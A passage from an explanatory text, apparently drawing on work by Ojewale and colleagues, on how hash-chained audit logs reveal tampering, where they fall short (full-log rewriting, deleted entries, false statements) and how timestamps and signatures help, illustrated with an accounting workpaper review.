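| 3 | 630 | 483 | 490 |
| 4 | 218 | 599 | 648 |

A checker who recalculates the hashes gets 980 for the second entry, but the log has 979. If the forger corrects that hash as well, the third no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The toy method is easy to fool because it has only 1,000 possible results. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard method for which nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same hash. Their program reports the position of the first mismatch.

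The same calculation can protect the evidence. If the entry for the partner's approval includes the hash of log export B, anyone can later confirm that the file still holds the export the partner approved.

A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would still pass the check. It would also pass if they deleted the most recent entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures and registering the log with an outside timestamping service. A firm could send the latest hash to such a service every evening. Anyone who rewrote older entries would then also have to change a copy outside the firm's control. Entries made since the last evening could still be altered, and the log would still omit any event that nobody recorded.

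An intact chain doesn't show that the entries were true when people made them. If a client invents a log export, the export still has a valid hash. If a manager signs "all 25 accounts compared" after comparing three, the chain preserves the false statement. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them, and that people still have to judge who was responsible.

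The time between opening a workpaper and signing it gives a few clues about the review. If the manager signed for the 150-minute comparison 12 minutes after opening the workpaper, someone should ask how she did it. She may have used a script, in which case the file should contain its output. A long interval is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have compared every account or may have left the workpaper open over lunch. To find out which, someone has to read what the reviewer wrote about the 25 accounts and compare a few of the results with the system log.
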